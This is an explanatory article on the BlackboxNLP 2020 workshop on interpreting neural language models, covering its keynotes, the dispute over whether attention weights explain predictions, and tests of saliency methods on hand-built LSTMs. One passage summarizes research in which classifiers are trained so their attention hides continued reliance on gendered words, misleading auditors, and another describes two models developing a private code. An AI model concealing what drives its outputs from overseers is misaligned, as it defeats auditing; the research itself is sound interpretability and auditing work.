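# BlackboxNLP 2020: the third workshop on analyzing and interpreting neural networks for language

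## The workshop: organizers, program, keynotes and papers

BlackboxNLP 2020 was a one-day research workshop on the inner workings of neural networks that process language. It took place online on 20 November 2020, alongside EMNLP, one of the main yearly conferences in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds computer systems for human language. The "black box" in the name is the neural network. By 2020 neural networks had made NLP systems much more accurate, but nobody could explain in much detail how they arrived at their answers. The organizers of BlackboxNLP (2020) wanted to bring together researchers working on this problem and asked for ideas from psychology, linguistics and neuroscience as well as machine learning.

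### The models and the tools

A language model is a neural network trained to predict words from the text around them. BERT, which Google released in 2018, was the dominant one at the workshop. Its training has two stages. In pre-training, the network receives a huge amount of text with some words hidden, and the training procedure adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine what it computes) so that it predicts the hidden words better. In fine-tuning, a researcher trains the network further on one task, such as sorting film reviews into favorable and unfavorable, usually with far fewer examples.

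BERT is a Transformer, a network design from 2017 that consists of a stack of layers. For each word or piece of a word, every layer computes a vector of numbers and passes it to the next layer. This vector is the word's representation, or hidden state, at that layer. The smaller of the two original BERTs has 12 layers and about 110 million weights, which is tiny by 2026 standards. Several papers at the workshop instead studied LSTMs, an older design that reads a sentence one word at a time and updates a running summary of what it has read.

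The discussion below often refers to attention, saliency methods and probes. Attention is the step in which a layer combines information from different positions in the input, weighting each position by a number between 0 and 1 called an attention weight. A saliency method scores each input word by its effect on a prediction. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as part of speech, from a model's representations.

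### Organizers and format

Six people organized the workshop: Afra Alishahi and Grzegorz Chrupała of Tilburg University, Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion in Israel, Dieuwke Hupkes of the University of Amsterdam, Yuval Pinter of the Georgia Institute of Technology and Hassan Sajjad of the Qatar Computing Research Institute. Chrupała had co-organized both earlier editions, at EMNLP in 2018 and at the ACL conference in 2019. Alishahi had helped organize the first and Belinkov the second.

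The program chairs of EMNLP (2020) had moved the whole conference online early on because of the Covid-19 pandemic, so the workshop had to serve people in every time zone. The organizers split the day into three blocks and had speakers present twice. The first block opened at 8:00 a.m. London time, and the last ended at 3:45 the next morning. Keynotes and talks ran over Zoom, with live questions afterwards. Posters were shown in gather.town, a website where visitors move a small figure around a map and talk by video to whoever is nearby.

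In the preface to their proceedings, the organizers of BlackboxNLP (2020) counted 31 archival papers, which were full papers reviewed anonymously, and 9 extended abstracts, which could report work in progress. Six of the archival papers were presented as twelve-minute talks. The other 25 and the abstracts were presented as posters. The poster sessions also included papers from *Findings of EMNLP*, a new volume for papers that the conference judged sound but did not include in its main program. The editors of Findings at EMNLP (2020) worried that the volume would take submissions away from the workshops, so they offered its authors workshop slots, which were used for 139 papers. The full BlackboxNLP program lists 24 of these.

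### Three keynotes

Anna Rogers of the University of Copenhagen opened the day with a talk on how much of BERT a task needs. She started from the lottery ticket hypothesis. Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin had proposed that a network that starts from random weights contains a much smaller subnetwork (the "winning ticket") that can match the full network when trained alone from the same starting weights. Rogers asked whether the hypothesis still holds for BERT, which starts fine-tuning from pre-trained weights, and whether good subnetworks, if they exist, reveal how BERT does what it does.

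The study behind the talk is Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*. They fine-tuned BERT on a set of standard language-understanding tasks and then pruned it in two ways. Magnitude pruning removes the individual weights closest to zero. Structured pruning removes whole components, such as attention heads (the parallel units that carry out attention within a layer), beginning with those that matter least to the task. The surviving subnetworks performed about as well as the full model, and subnetworks of similar size drawn from the rest of BERT did worse, as the lottery ticket hypothesis predicts. But with structured pruning, even the worst subnetworks still learned the tasks fairly well when fine-tuned again, which explains the paper's title.

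The rest of the study was disappointing for interpretability, but it was probably the more useful part. The surviving heads were not the ones that do recognizable linguistic work. They varied from one fine-tuning run to the next, and meaningful attention patterns did not explain their success. A subnetwork can be enough for a task without being *the* mechanism the full model uses to perform it, and anyone who isolates a small part of a network today faces the same problem.

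In one of the six talks, *Dissecting Lottery Ticket Transformers* (2020), Rajiv Movva and Jason Zhao examined how pruning changes the representations inside translation models. Earlier work had shown that these models can lose a large share of their weights without much drop in BLEU, the usual automatic measure of translation quality. Movva and Zhao pruned more and more low-magnitude weights and probed the model as they went. Complex semantic information degraded first. The higher layers drifted furthest from those of the unpruned model, the early layers took over more of the encoding, and the attention patterns hardly changed. A model can therefore keep its BLEU score while losing information internally, and someone who looked only at attention would have missed most of the change.

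Roger Levy of MIT asked whether language models were becoming more human-like or just more accurate. His approach treats the model as a subject in a psycholinguistic experiment. The usual measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a word given the words before it:

surprisal(wᵢ) = −log₂ P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

A word to which the model gives a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of one in a thousand has about 10 bits. People tend to read high-surprisal words more slowly, so surprisal can be compared with human reading times. In "The horse raced past the barn fell," readers stumble at "fell" because they have taken "raced" for the main verb. They don't stumble if the sentence begins "The horse that was raced past the barn". A model that tracks the grammar as people do should therefore show higher surprisal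 at "fell" in the first version than in the second. The test requires only the model's probabilities, not a probe or access to the network's internals.

Levy reported impressive results from models trained on large amounts of text alone, and a clear advantage for models with a symbolic component when training text was scarce. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (Hu, Gauthier and colleagues, 2020), which Levy co-wrote, illustrates the evidence. The study tested 20 combinations of model type and amount of training data on 34 sets of English sentences. Within the range tested, up to about 40 million words, the type of model made more difference than the amount of data. Models that build an explicit parse tree as they go did better than plain sequential ones. A model's skill at predicting ordinary text was a poor guide to how well it handled syntax.

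The claim about scale has held up, since models without any built-in grammar kept improving as their training data grew. The claim about scarce data is less settled. In the BabyLM Challenge, a recurring competition that began in 2023, researchers train models on no more than 100 million words. The strongest entry in the first year was a modified BERT with no symbolic component, which shows that a model can learn from little text without an explicit grammar. This doesn't refute Levy's comparison, which covered particular architectures trained on smaller corpora.

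Idan Blank of UCLA proposed that research on language models and research on the brain could each serve as a tool for the other. He began with evidence that language is separate from the rest of high-level thought in people. Some patients with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their ability to use language, can still do arithmetic and solve logical problems, and the brain areas that respond to sentences are fairly inactive during such tasks. Blank argued that if the two are separate in people, researchers should narrow what they expect of a system that has learned only language. Such a system might fail a reasoning puzzle despite having learned language, or write fluently without being able to reason. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024), by Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues including Blank, later developed the point. Models have since become far better at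 reasoning, in good part through training that goes beyond predicting text, but it is still a mistake to infer that a model can think because it can use language.

In the other half of his talk, Blank reported that some NLP systems accurately predict brain responses to language. To test this, researchers record brain activity while volunteers read or hear sentences, run the same sentences through a language model, and fit a linear regression that maps the model's representations to the recordings. They then check the predictions on held-out recordings. Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues had compared 43 models this way in a 2020 preprint. The best came close to the highest score that the noise in the recordings allows, at least on some datasets, and models better at predicting the next word also tended to predict brain responses better.

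The result was exciting, but it needs a large caveat. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, again including Blank, reanalyzed three of the datasets. Brain recordings made close together in time resemble each other, so if the held-back recordings are a random sample, many of them have near neighbors in the training data. With that kind of split, a trivial feature that encodes only closeness in time beat the language models. Untrained models, which had also seemed to predict brain activity, explained nothing beyond what sentence length and position in the passage already explained. Some correspondence may well survive stricter tests, but a high score alone is weak evidence of shared mechanisms.

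### When to stop: Newman and colleagues

The other five talks were about particular experiments on networks. Jasmijn Bastings and Katja Filippova argued for using saliency methods rather than attention to explain predictions. Hao (2020) tested saliency methods on networks with hand-set weights in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) compared 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. Merchant and Rahimtoroghi (2020) traced how fine-tuning changes representations in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* Later sections discuss these four papers.

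In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) at Stanford examined how models learn when to stop generating text, a detail that most researchers took for granted. Researchers usually add a special end-of-sequence item (EOS) to the vocabulary and train the model to predict it like any other word. Networks trained this way often do badly on sequences longer than those in their training data, and the group thought that learning to predict EOS might be part of the problem.

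To test this, they trained pairs of networks, one with the EOS item and one without. A network trained without it cannot end its own output, so they compared the two in what they called an oracle setting, forcing both to generate up to the correct length at test time. This ruled out early stopping as an explanation, so any remaining difference had to come from how training on EOS had changed the network.

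In one task, the network reads a string of opening brackets of several types and has to produce the closing brackets in the right order, which requires keeping track of which are still open. Networks trained without EOS extrapolated well to strings 10 times longer than any in training. Another task was SCAN, an artificial dataset in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In SCAN's length test, the correct outputs are longer than any in training, and the networks without EOS achieved a 40% improvement over those with it.

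Newman and colleagues then examined the hidden states to find out why. Networks trained with EOS tended to arrange their hidden states by position in the sequence, even where position was irrelevant to the task. This arrangement helps predict where a training example ends, but it fails at positions not seen in training. In other cases, the hidden states moved into a cluster once EOS became the most likely prediction, and they stayed there no matter how long the experimenters made the network continue.

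The paper identifies a problem but does little to solve it. Outside an experiment, the correct length isn't known in advance, so a practical system still needs a way to decide when to stop, and today's chatbots still generate an end marker. Later research on longer sequences has focused more on how Transformers encode position. Still, the paper shows that a choice that seems minor can affect what a network represents. It received one of the workshop's two outstanding paper awards, according to the publication list of Hewitt, its second author.

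### The shared mission and the posters

The 2020 edition also introduced a "shared interpretation mission", the workshop's first attempt at a common exercise for its participants. One submission to it, Jaap Jumelet's diagNNose, got a demonstration slot and became the last paper in the proceedings. It describes an open-source library for analyzing the activations of neural networks (the values that their units take as they process an input). The library combined several techniques in one package, and Jumelet demonstrated it on subject-verb agreement, testing whether a language model assigns a higher probability to "the keys are" than to "the keys is". The library was useful because many groups in 2020 still wrote such tools from scratch for every paper.

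The largest group of posters in the BlackboxNLP proceedings concerned what models encode about specific subjects, such as numbers, word senses, factual knowledge, rhetoric or the participants in an event. Several papers dealt with generalization to new words or with compositionality, which is how the meaning of a whole depends on its parts. Others built adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail, or compared methods of searching for them. A smaller group was about explanation itself, including one paper that tried to define the word "explanation". Eight of the 32 titles in the volume contain "BERT", counting puns on the name.

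### Later editions and "mechanistic interpretability"

The series has continued every year since, always at EMNLP. The biggest change around it has been the growth of a second community with much the same aims. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who had both reviewed papers for the 2020 workshop, wrote a history of the two communities, *Mechanistic?* (2024), for that year's edition. They recall that the first BlackboxNLP immediately became one of the most popular workshops at any conference of its parent association. In 2020 the association gave interpretability its own track in the main conference.

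In March 2020, Chris Olah and other researchers at OpenAI began publishing a series of online articles about image-recognition networks. Olah called the approach "mechanistic interpretability", partly to distinguish it from the saliency methods then standard in computer vision. The researchers aimed to reverse-engineer a network, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. In 2021 the work moved on to language models, where NLP researchers had been probing representations and studying individual neurons for about five years.

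According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, culture divided the two groups more than method did. Many of the newcomers came to the field from outside NLP because they worried that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Until mid-2023, they mostly published on blogs and forums that the older group did not read. NLP researchers complained that the newcomers kept reinventing known techniques. The organizers of the 2023 workshop invited some of the newcomers to a panel on the divide.

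Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of the word "mechanistic". The strictest covers only research that identifies causal mechanisms at the level of a network's intermediate representations. A looser technical use includes any study of a model's internals. The other two are social, applying the word either to whatever the newer community produces or to all interpretability research. Much of BlackboxNLP 2020 was mechanistic interpretability in the looser technical sense, although no title in its proceedings includes the word. A good part of it does not meet the strict definition, because a probe can show that information is present in a representation without showing that the model uses it.

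Their history is told from the NLP side, and someone from the newer community might well put more weight on what that community added, such as the study of how attention heads work together. But the program of BlackboxNLP (2025), held in Suzhou, China, supports their sense that the groups were converging. Mechanistic interpretability was first in its list of topics. The shared task was to locate, inside language models, causal variables and circuits, which are small sets of components that carry out a particular behavior. This is a much more sharply defined exercise than the "mission" of 2020. Belinkov was the only one of the six 2020 organizers who remained. The organizers accepted 28 full papers and 26 extended abstracts from 99 submissions, and one title in the volume still mentioned BERT.

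The organizers of BlackboxNLP (2026) scheduled the ninth edition for 28 October 2026 in Budapest and announced a Reproducibility Challenge. Their call cites, among other works, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, and a study of how far linear probes rely on clues in the text.

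## Whether attention weights explain a prediction

Attention weights are easy to read as an explanation of a network's prediction. Each input word has a weight, the weights add up to 1, and a researcher can shade the words by weight to show what the network seems to have relied on. By 2019 such visualizations were common in NLP papers, and researchers had begun to dispute whether the weights explained predictions at all.

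### The networks in the dispute

Most of the evidence came from one simple design, a text classifier with a single attention step. One LSTM reads the text forwards, another reads it backwards, and together they produce a hidden state hᵢ for each word i. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, the workshop's position paper on the subject, give the attention step as a score eᵢ for each hidden state and a weight αᵢ computed from the scores:

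eᵢ = vᵀ tanh(W_h hᵢ + W_q q)

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ)

The network learns v, W_h and W_q in training. The query q stands for a second text, such as a question about the first. If there is only one text, q is a learned constant or drops out. The network then adds up the hidden states in proportion to their weights, and a final layer with weights θ turns the sum into a prediction ŷ (σ converts the result into a probability):

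h_α = Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ  and  ŷ = σ(θ · h_α)

The final layer receives only the weighted sum of the hidden states, so different weights can give nearly the same prediction when those states are similar. Suppose a text has two words and each hidden state is a single number, 1.00 for the first and 0.98 for the second. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give a sum of 0.998. Swapping them gives 0.982, so the prediction hardly changes, although the shaded picture now highlights the other word. With hidden states of 1.00 and 0.20, the same swap would reduce the sum from 0.92 to 0.28. Hidden states in an LSTM tend to be similar because each one also carries information from the words around it.

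### The argument before the workshop

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). On IMDB film reviews, the average τ between the attention and gradient-based rankings was 0.37 with an LSTM and about 0.65 with a layer that handles each word separately.

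They also shuffled the weights of each text 100 times, often with little effect on the output. Then they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the prediction by no more than 0.01, and found some for many texts. In one hostile review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitutes highlighted "was", but the classification stayed the same. In hospital records of patients with diabetes, however, moving the weights did change the output, probably because a few words are enough to identify the diagnosis.

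Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights rank the hidden states correctly by importance, regardless of how those states relate to the original words. They set the weights to zero one at a time, starting with the highest, rescaled the rest, and counted how many removals it took to change the predicted class. They then repeated this with the weights ordered by the gradient of the output with respect to each one. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention step, the texts on which the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those on which the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as the gradient or better.

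The reply came from Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*. (Both later worked on the 2020 workshop.) They objected that Jain and Wallace had treated the weights as free-standing numbers. A trained network computes its weights with parameters that it learned together with everything else, so substitutes invented separately for each text don't belong to any actual model. They proposed four tests:

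- **Uniform weights.** They trained networks with equal weights on all words. On two news datasets this cost almost nothing, so they dropped those datasets: a network that doesn't need attention is a poor place to test it.
- **Random seeds.** They trained eight copies from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway. For diabetes records without the diagnosis, the variation was already large.
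- **Weights as a guide.** They froze the LSTM's attention weights and gave them to a simpler network that processes each word alone. On IMDB it reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.905, against 0.863 with uniform weights.
- **A trained adversary.** They trained a whole second network to copy the first one's predictions with attention weights as different as possible. It managed this on several datasets, though with less extreme weights than Jain and Wallace had found. As guides for the simple network, the adversary's weights mostly did badly, scoring 0.700 on IMDB.

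If the weights help a second network, the third test shows that they carry information about which words matter for the task, but the first network may still have reached its own prediction some other way. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on the kind of explanation someone wants. A faithful explanation reflects what the model actually computed, while a plausible one looks convincing to people, whether or not it is faithful. They thought attention could still supply plausible explanations, but their adversary gave reason to doubt that it could supply a single faithful one.

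In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers with a penalty for attention to chosen words, such as gendered pronouns. The weights on those words fell almost to nothing, yet most of the models kept their accuracy and still relied on the words. In the LSTMs, information about the words had moved into neighboring hidden states. In a very small study, people who saw text highlighted according to the manipulated weights thought gender had played no part in the predictions. An auditor therefore can't rule out bias in a model by looking at its attention weights.

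Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, questioned the choice of task. When a classifier reads only one text, each word's score depends on its own hidden state and some constants, so attention scales each word up or down more than it searches for something. Training with uniform weights lowered the accuracy of such classifiers by about half a percentage point on average. On SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell by almost 42 points from 75.7%.

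That contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because in the SNLI network that the paper describes, the second sentence affects the prediction only through the attention weights. Uniform weights remove its influence completely, and the remaining 34% accuracy is about what guessing among three labels would achieve. The translation results are better evidence, since information can also reach a translation model's output by other routes. Uniform weights lowered the BLEU score from 31.3 to about 21. But even if a network needs attention, its attention weights might not identify the words it relied on, and Jain and Wallace had found only modest correlations on SNLI too.

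### Bastings and Filippova: why not use saliency methods?

By 2020 researchers were trying to make attention weights better explanations, for example by training LSTMs to keep their hidden states further apart. Bastings and Filippova thought much of this effort was misdirected. They pointed out that researchers in the debate seldom stated what the explanation was for or who would use it. Usually the implied goal was to find the input words that mattered most to a prediction, and the implied user was a model developer. A developer looking for faults needs, above all, an explanation that is faithful to how the model made its prediction. A plausible but wrong explanation would be worse than none, because it could hide the fault.

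For this goal and user, they saw no good reason to prefer attention. Attention weights describe one point in the middle of the computation, where the hidden states have already mixed information from several words. Saliency methods generally cover the whole path from input to output. Researchers were even judging attention by how well it agreed with gradients, when they could have used the gradients directly.

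The methods differ in what they measure. In the formulas below, xᵢ is the embedding of word i (its input vector), x is the whole input, and f_c(x) is the model's output for class c.

**Plain gradient** is the length of the derivative of the output with respect to the word's embedding:

‖∇ₓᵢ f_c(x)‖₂

It measures how strongly the output would respond to a small change in the word, which isn't quite the same as how much the word contributed.

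**Gradient×input** multiplies the derivative by the embedding itself:

∇ₓᵢ f_c(x) · xᵢ

Suppose a toy model computes f = 3x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 2. The plain gradient ranks x₁ higher, 3 to 1, but gradient×input ranks x₂ higher, 2 to 0.3, because x₂ contributed more to this output.

**Integrated gradients** deals with saturation, where a model is so sure of its answer that small changes have no effect and the gradient is near zero. The method starts from a neutral baseline b, such as all zeros, moves to the real input in m steps, and averages the gradients along the way:

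(1/m) Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∇ₓᵢ f_c(b + (k/m)(x − b)) · (xᵢ − bᵢ)

If f rises with x up to 1 and then stays flat, its gradient at x = 2 is zero, and so is gradient×input. Integrated gradients from a baseline of 0 gives the input a score of about 1, which is the full output.

**Layer-wise relevance propagation** treats the output as a quantity of relevance and passes it backwards through the layers. Each type of layer has a rule for dividing the relevance among its inputs, and the process continues until all the relevance has reached the words.

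**Occlusion** removes a word, here by setting its embedding to zero, and records the change:

f_c(x) − f_c(x with xᵢ = 0)

Bastings and Filippova expected two practical objections. The first was that attention is easier to extract, and they replied that a gradient takes one line of code in a standard library. The second was that attention takes less computation because it needs only a forward pass through the network. They replied that many saliency methods need just one additional backward pass. This second reply works for the two simplest methods but is weaker for integrated gradients, which needs a gradient at every step, and for occlusion, which needs an extra forward pass for every word.

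They conceded that studying what attention does inside a network remained worthwhile, and that attention might suit other users. In one earlier study, attention trained on human annotations had helped people finish a task faster. They endorsed no particular saliency method and acknowledged that some had given unreliable results. Occluding part of a text produces an input unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. More fundamentally, a list of scores for single words can't express how words interact.

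Their case against attention seems right for their stated goal. The case for saliency methods is weaker, because a method can cover the whole computation and still summarize it badly. Hao reported this at the same workshop for networks whose workings were known.

### Two workshop papers in favor of attention

In *Structured Self-Attention Weights Encode Semantics in Sentiment Analysis*, Wu, Nguyen and Ong (2020) studied Transformers rather than LSTMs. Each Transformer layer has several attention heads, so a word has no single attention weight. They trained networks with six layers of eight heads on rating the sentiment of sentences from film reviews and on tracking the emotional tone of people's spoken stories about their lives. To get one score per word, they started with a total attention of 1 at the top of the network and passed it down layer by layer in proportion to the weights. They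 ignored the rest of the network, including the connections that carry information past the attention step.

They then compared the scores with volunteers' ratings of nearly 14,000 English words from unpleasant to pleasant. If attention follows emotional meaning, very unpleasant and very pleasant words should score high and neutral words low, forming a U-shaped curve. Wu and colleagues fitted a quadratic equation and found the U on both tasks (the coefficient on the squared term was 0.283 for the reviews and 0.242 for the stories, with standard errors of about 0.04). Scores based on the plain gradient showed no clear U on either task.

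So the attention weights weren't arbitrary, and the pattern is unlikely to be a fluke because it appeared on two quite different datasets. But the dictionary records what words mean to people, so a match with it is evidence that the weights seem plausible to people. The lack of a U-shaped pattern for gradients could just as well mean that the network was sensitive to words people would not have picked.

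Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, made the more serious challenge, because they tested whether an explanation is useful to its recipient. A classifier makes a prediction, an "explainer" selects a few words from the text, and a "layperson" has to guess the prediction from those words alone. The share of correct guesses is the communication success rate. The layperson was usually a simple linear classifier trained on the selected words, but in a further experiment it was a human reader.

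The percentages below are for explanations of the same LSTM-type classifier. The machine received 5 words per text for SST (single sentences from film reviews) and 10 for IMDB and Yelp. The human readers received 5 shuffled words from each of 200 IMDB reviews.

| How Treviso and Martins chose the words | SST, machine | IMDB, machine | Yelp, machine | IMDB, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 69.4 | 67.3 | 58.3 | not tested |
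| Gradient×input | 79.4 | 86.3 | 70.5 | 73.5 |
| Erasure | 80.1 | 92.2 | 78.7 | 89.3 |
| Highest attention weight | 84.2 | 93.1 | 81.0 | 89.3 |

Attention beat gradient×input every time, by almost 16 points with human readers. Its tie with erasure is harder to interpret because both methods used attention weights to choose words. Unlike the occlusion method above, this version of erasure blanked out the word with the highest attention weight, ran the classifier again and repeated. The comparison left out integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation.

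A deeper difficulty is that a word can help someone guess a prediction without having caused it. In one experiment, Treviso and Martins trained an explainer and a machine layperson together to maximize their communication success. On IMDB, people then guessed 96.8% of predictions from fewer than three words on average. On SNLI, people guessed only 58%, while the machine reached 93.5%, apparently because the training had produced a code private to the two models. Treviso and Martins themselves treated communication success as a measure of plausibility. That may be the right measure for an explanation meant for an ordinary reader, a case Bastings and Filippova had left room for, but it doesn't help a developer much.

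### The question since 2020

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, reran Jain and Wallace's correlation test with five newer saliency methods, on an LSTM and on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Attention again agreed poorly with the other methods. On DistilBERT, the saliency methods also agreed poorly with each other. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activations with those for a reference input, had an average correlation (τ) between 0.05 and 0.22 across five datasets. Only pairs of methods that use similar techniques agreed much more closely. On IMDB, DeepLIFT agreed more with attention (0.25) than with integrated gradients (0.14).

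This largely removes low correlation as an argument against attention, at least in Transformers. It is an equal problem for Bastings and Filippova's advice to use saliency methods instead, since a developer who follows it must still choose among methods that rank the words differently. Part of the disagreement comes from τ itself, which weights the order of unimportant words as heavily as the order of important ones. In one example, most methods highlighted the same word, but the average τ was only 0.01. Neely and colleagues recommended trying several methods and having people check the results against their intuition, but that would again favor explanations that seem plausible.

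The other evidence against attention weights as explanations has held up better. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) analyzes a simple attention-based network mathematically and concludes that methods applied after training can capture more useful information than the weights alone.

Researchers now tend to use the attention weights of large language models as data from which to build an explanation. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) estimates which earlier words led a model to generate a given passage. Averaging the weights over all heads is unreliable, so the method learns how much to trust each head from experiments that remove parts of the input and measure the effect. The resulting scores performed as well as those from methods that need many such removals for every new passage, and took much less computation. Attention can thus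 predict influence well once someone has calibrated it against interventions, which nobody had done for the shaded pictures of 2019.

Other work seeks to explain the weights themselves. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traced how internal features of a language model affect one another on a given prompt. It held the attention weights fixed, so its diagrams could not show why a head attended to one word rather than another. A follow-up from Anthropic that year, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, began to address this by breaking each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the position it attends to.

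## Checks on interpretability methods: hand-built networks and repeated training runs

When a saliency method highlights words that seem wrong, either the method has failed or the network relied on those words. It is hard to tell which with a trained network, because nobody knows beforehand what it computes. Hao therefore set every weight of several small LSTMs by hand, so that their computations were known, and used them to test five saliency methods: occlusion, plain gradient, gradient×input, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation.

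Other researchers had already built datasets in which they controlled which parts of the input mattered. But a network trained on such data may still learn something its designers didn't intend. Setting the weights by hand removes that doubt.

### Counting letters

The tasks use strings of symbols instead of English:

- **Counting.** Does a string of a's and b's contain more a's than b's?
- **Subsequences.** Does a string contain "ab", "bc", "cd" or "dc", in that order but not necessarily side by side? The string "acb" does, because an "a" comes before a "b".
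- **Brackets.** Which closing bracket must come next? After "[([]" the answer is ")".

Hao built one network for counting, one for brackets and two for subsequences. All four solve their tasks perfectly.

In the counting network, the LSTM's running memory is a single number, the counter c. Each "a" adds v to c and each "b" subtracts v, where v = tanh(u) and tanh is a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The final score for "more a's" is tanh(c), and the network outputs yes if this score exceeds a fixed threshold of tanh(v)/2. With u = 0.5, v is about 0.462 and the threshold is about 0.216.

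On "aaabb" the counter goes from 0.462 up to 1.386 and back down to 0.462. The score is tanh(0.462) = 0.432, so the answer is yes. Four of the methods then give these attributions:

| Method | Each "a" | Each "b" |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | +0.432 | −0.296 |
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient×input | +0.320 | −0.320 |
| Integrated gradients | +0.432 | −0.432 |

Without one "a", the counter ends at 0 and the score falls from 0.432 to 0, so the "a" gets 0.432. Without one "b", the counter ends at 0.924 and the score rises to 0.728, so the "b" gets 0.432 − 0.728 = −0.296. The two values differ in size only because tanh flattens as the counter grows.

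The plain gradient gives zeros because of how the letters are encoded. An "a" is entered as the pair (1, 0) and a "b" as (0, 1). For either letter, the derivative is +0.320 for the first number and −0.320 for the second, and Hao adds the two, which gives zero. This is a slightly harsh test of the method, since many researchers use the length of the derivative vector instead. That would give every letter a score of 0.452, but it still wouldn't distinguish an "a" from a "b".

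On the counting task, Hao expected scores of roughly equal size and opposite sign, and gradient×input and integrated gradients produced them. No other combination of method and network in the study fully matched expectations. Layer-wise relevance propagation failed whenever the counter returned to zero partway through the input. In "aabbb", the counter is at zero after four letters, so the memory contributes nothing to the next step, and the method assigns all the relevance to the last "b" and passes none back to the earlier letters.

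### Two networks with the same answers

The two subsequence networks give the same answer for every string but work differently. One has seven counters, of which four count the letters seen so far and three count the b's, c's and d's that complete one of the listed pairs. The other simulates a finite-state automaton, a device that is always in one of a few states and moves to a new state with each letter. At every step, this network erases its memory and stores only the new state and the latest letter.

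All five methods failed on the finite-state network. Plain gradient, gradient×input and layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted at most the final letter, and integrated gradients produced no recognizable pattern. Occlusion's scores looked erratic because setting a letter to zero also sets the hidden state to zero, which is this network's starting state, so everything before that letter is lost. In "aacb", occluding the "c" leaves only "b", which changes the answer from yes to no, so the irrelevant "c" gets credit for the yes. Occluding the first "a" leaves "acb", for which the answer is still yes, so that "a" gets no credit.

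To compare the methods quantitatively, Hao took 100 random strings that contained a listed pair and repeatedly removed the highest-scoring letter from each, recomputing the scores after each removal, until no listed pair remained. A good method should need few removals.

| Share of the string removed (%) | Seven-counter network | Finite-state network |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
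| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Gradient×input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Plain gradient | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| Removing letters at random | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |

Integrated gradients came close to the optimum on one network and did barely better than chance on the other, though both solve the same problem. A method that works on one network may therefore fail on another, and someone with a trained network can't tell from its accuracy which of the two it resembles. This seems to be the most important result in the paper, and it is a problem for Bastings and Filippova's advice to use saliency methods instead of attention.

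### Saturation and nearly identical networks

All three gradient-based methods failed in a different way on the bracket network, where they returned only zeros. The cause was saturation, since tanh is almost flat at the large values this network feeds into it.

Hao tested this by varying u in the seven-counter network from 0.6 to 64 and explaining the same string, "accb", each time. Gradient×input gave only zeros from u = 8 upwards. Integrated gradients still gave nonzero scores at 64, as its design would suggest, but the scores kept changing with u. The networks with u = 8, 16 and 64 classify every string identically, and their values of v differ by less than 0.001, but their heatmaps were visibly different.

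This is surprising because gradient-based methods are supposed to have implementation invariance, which means that two networks that compute the same function should get the same heatmap. As Hao notes, the three functions are not exactly equal, so the property isn't violated. The functions differ much more than their answers do. Integrated gradients starts from an all-zero baseline and evaluates the network on fractions of a letter along the way to the real input. A tenth of an "a" adds about 0.66 to a counter when u = 8, but about 1.00 when u = 64. This difference affects the heatmap but never an answer, because real strings contain only whole letters.

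### How much do hand-built networks prove?

Training may never produce networks like these. To keep the LSTM's gates (which control what enters and leaves the memory) fully open, Hao used a constant of 50, which puts them within about 2 × 10⁻²² of 1. With a constant of 7, the counting network still got all 1,000 test strings right, but the blank scores from layer-wise relevance propagation appeared in only 22% of them, compared with 99.8% at a constant of 12. That failure therefore depends heavily on extreme weights. However, earlier studies had found that trained LSTMs do learn to use their memory for counting, so the counter networks are fairly plausible as models of trained networks, more so than the finite-state network.

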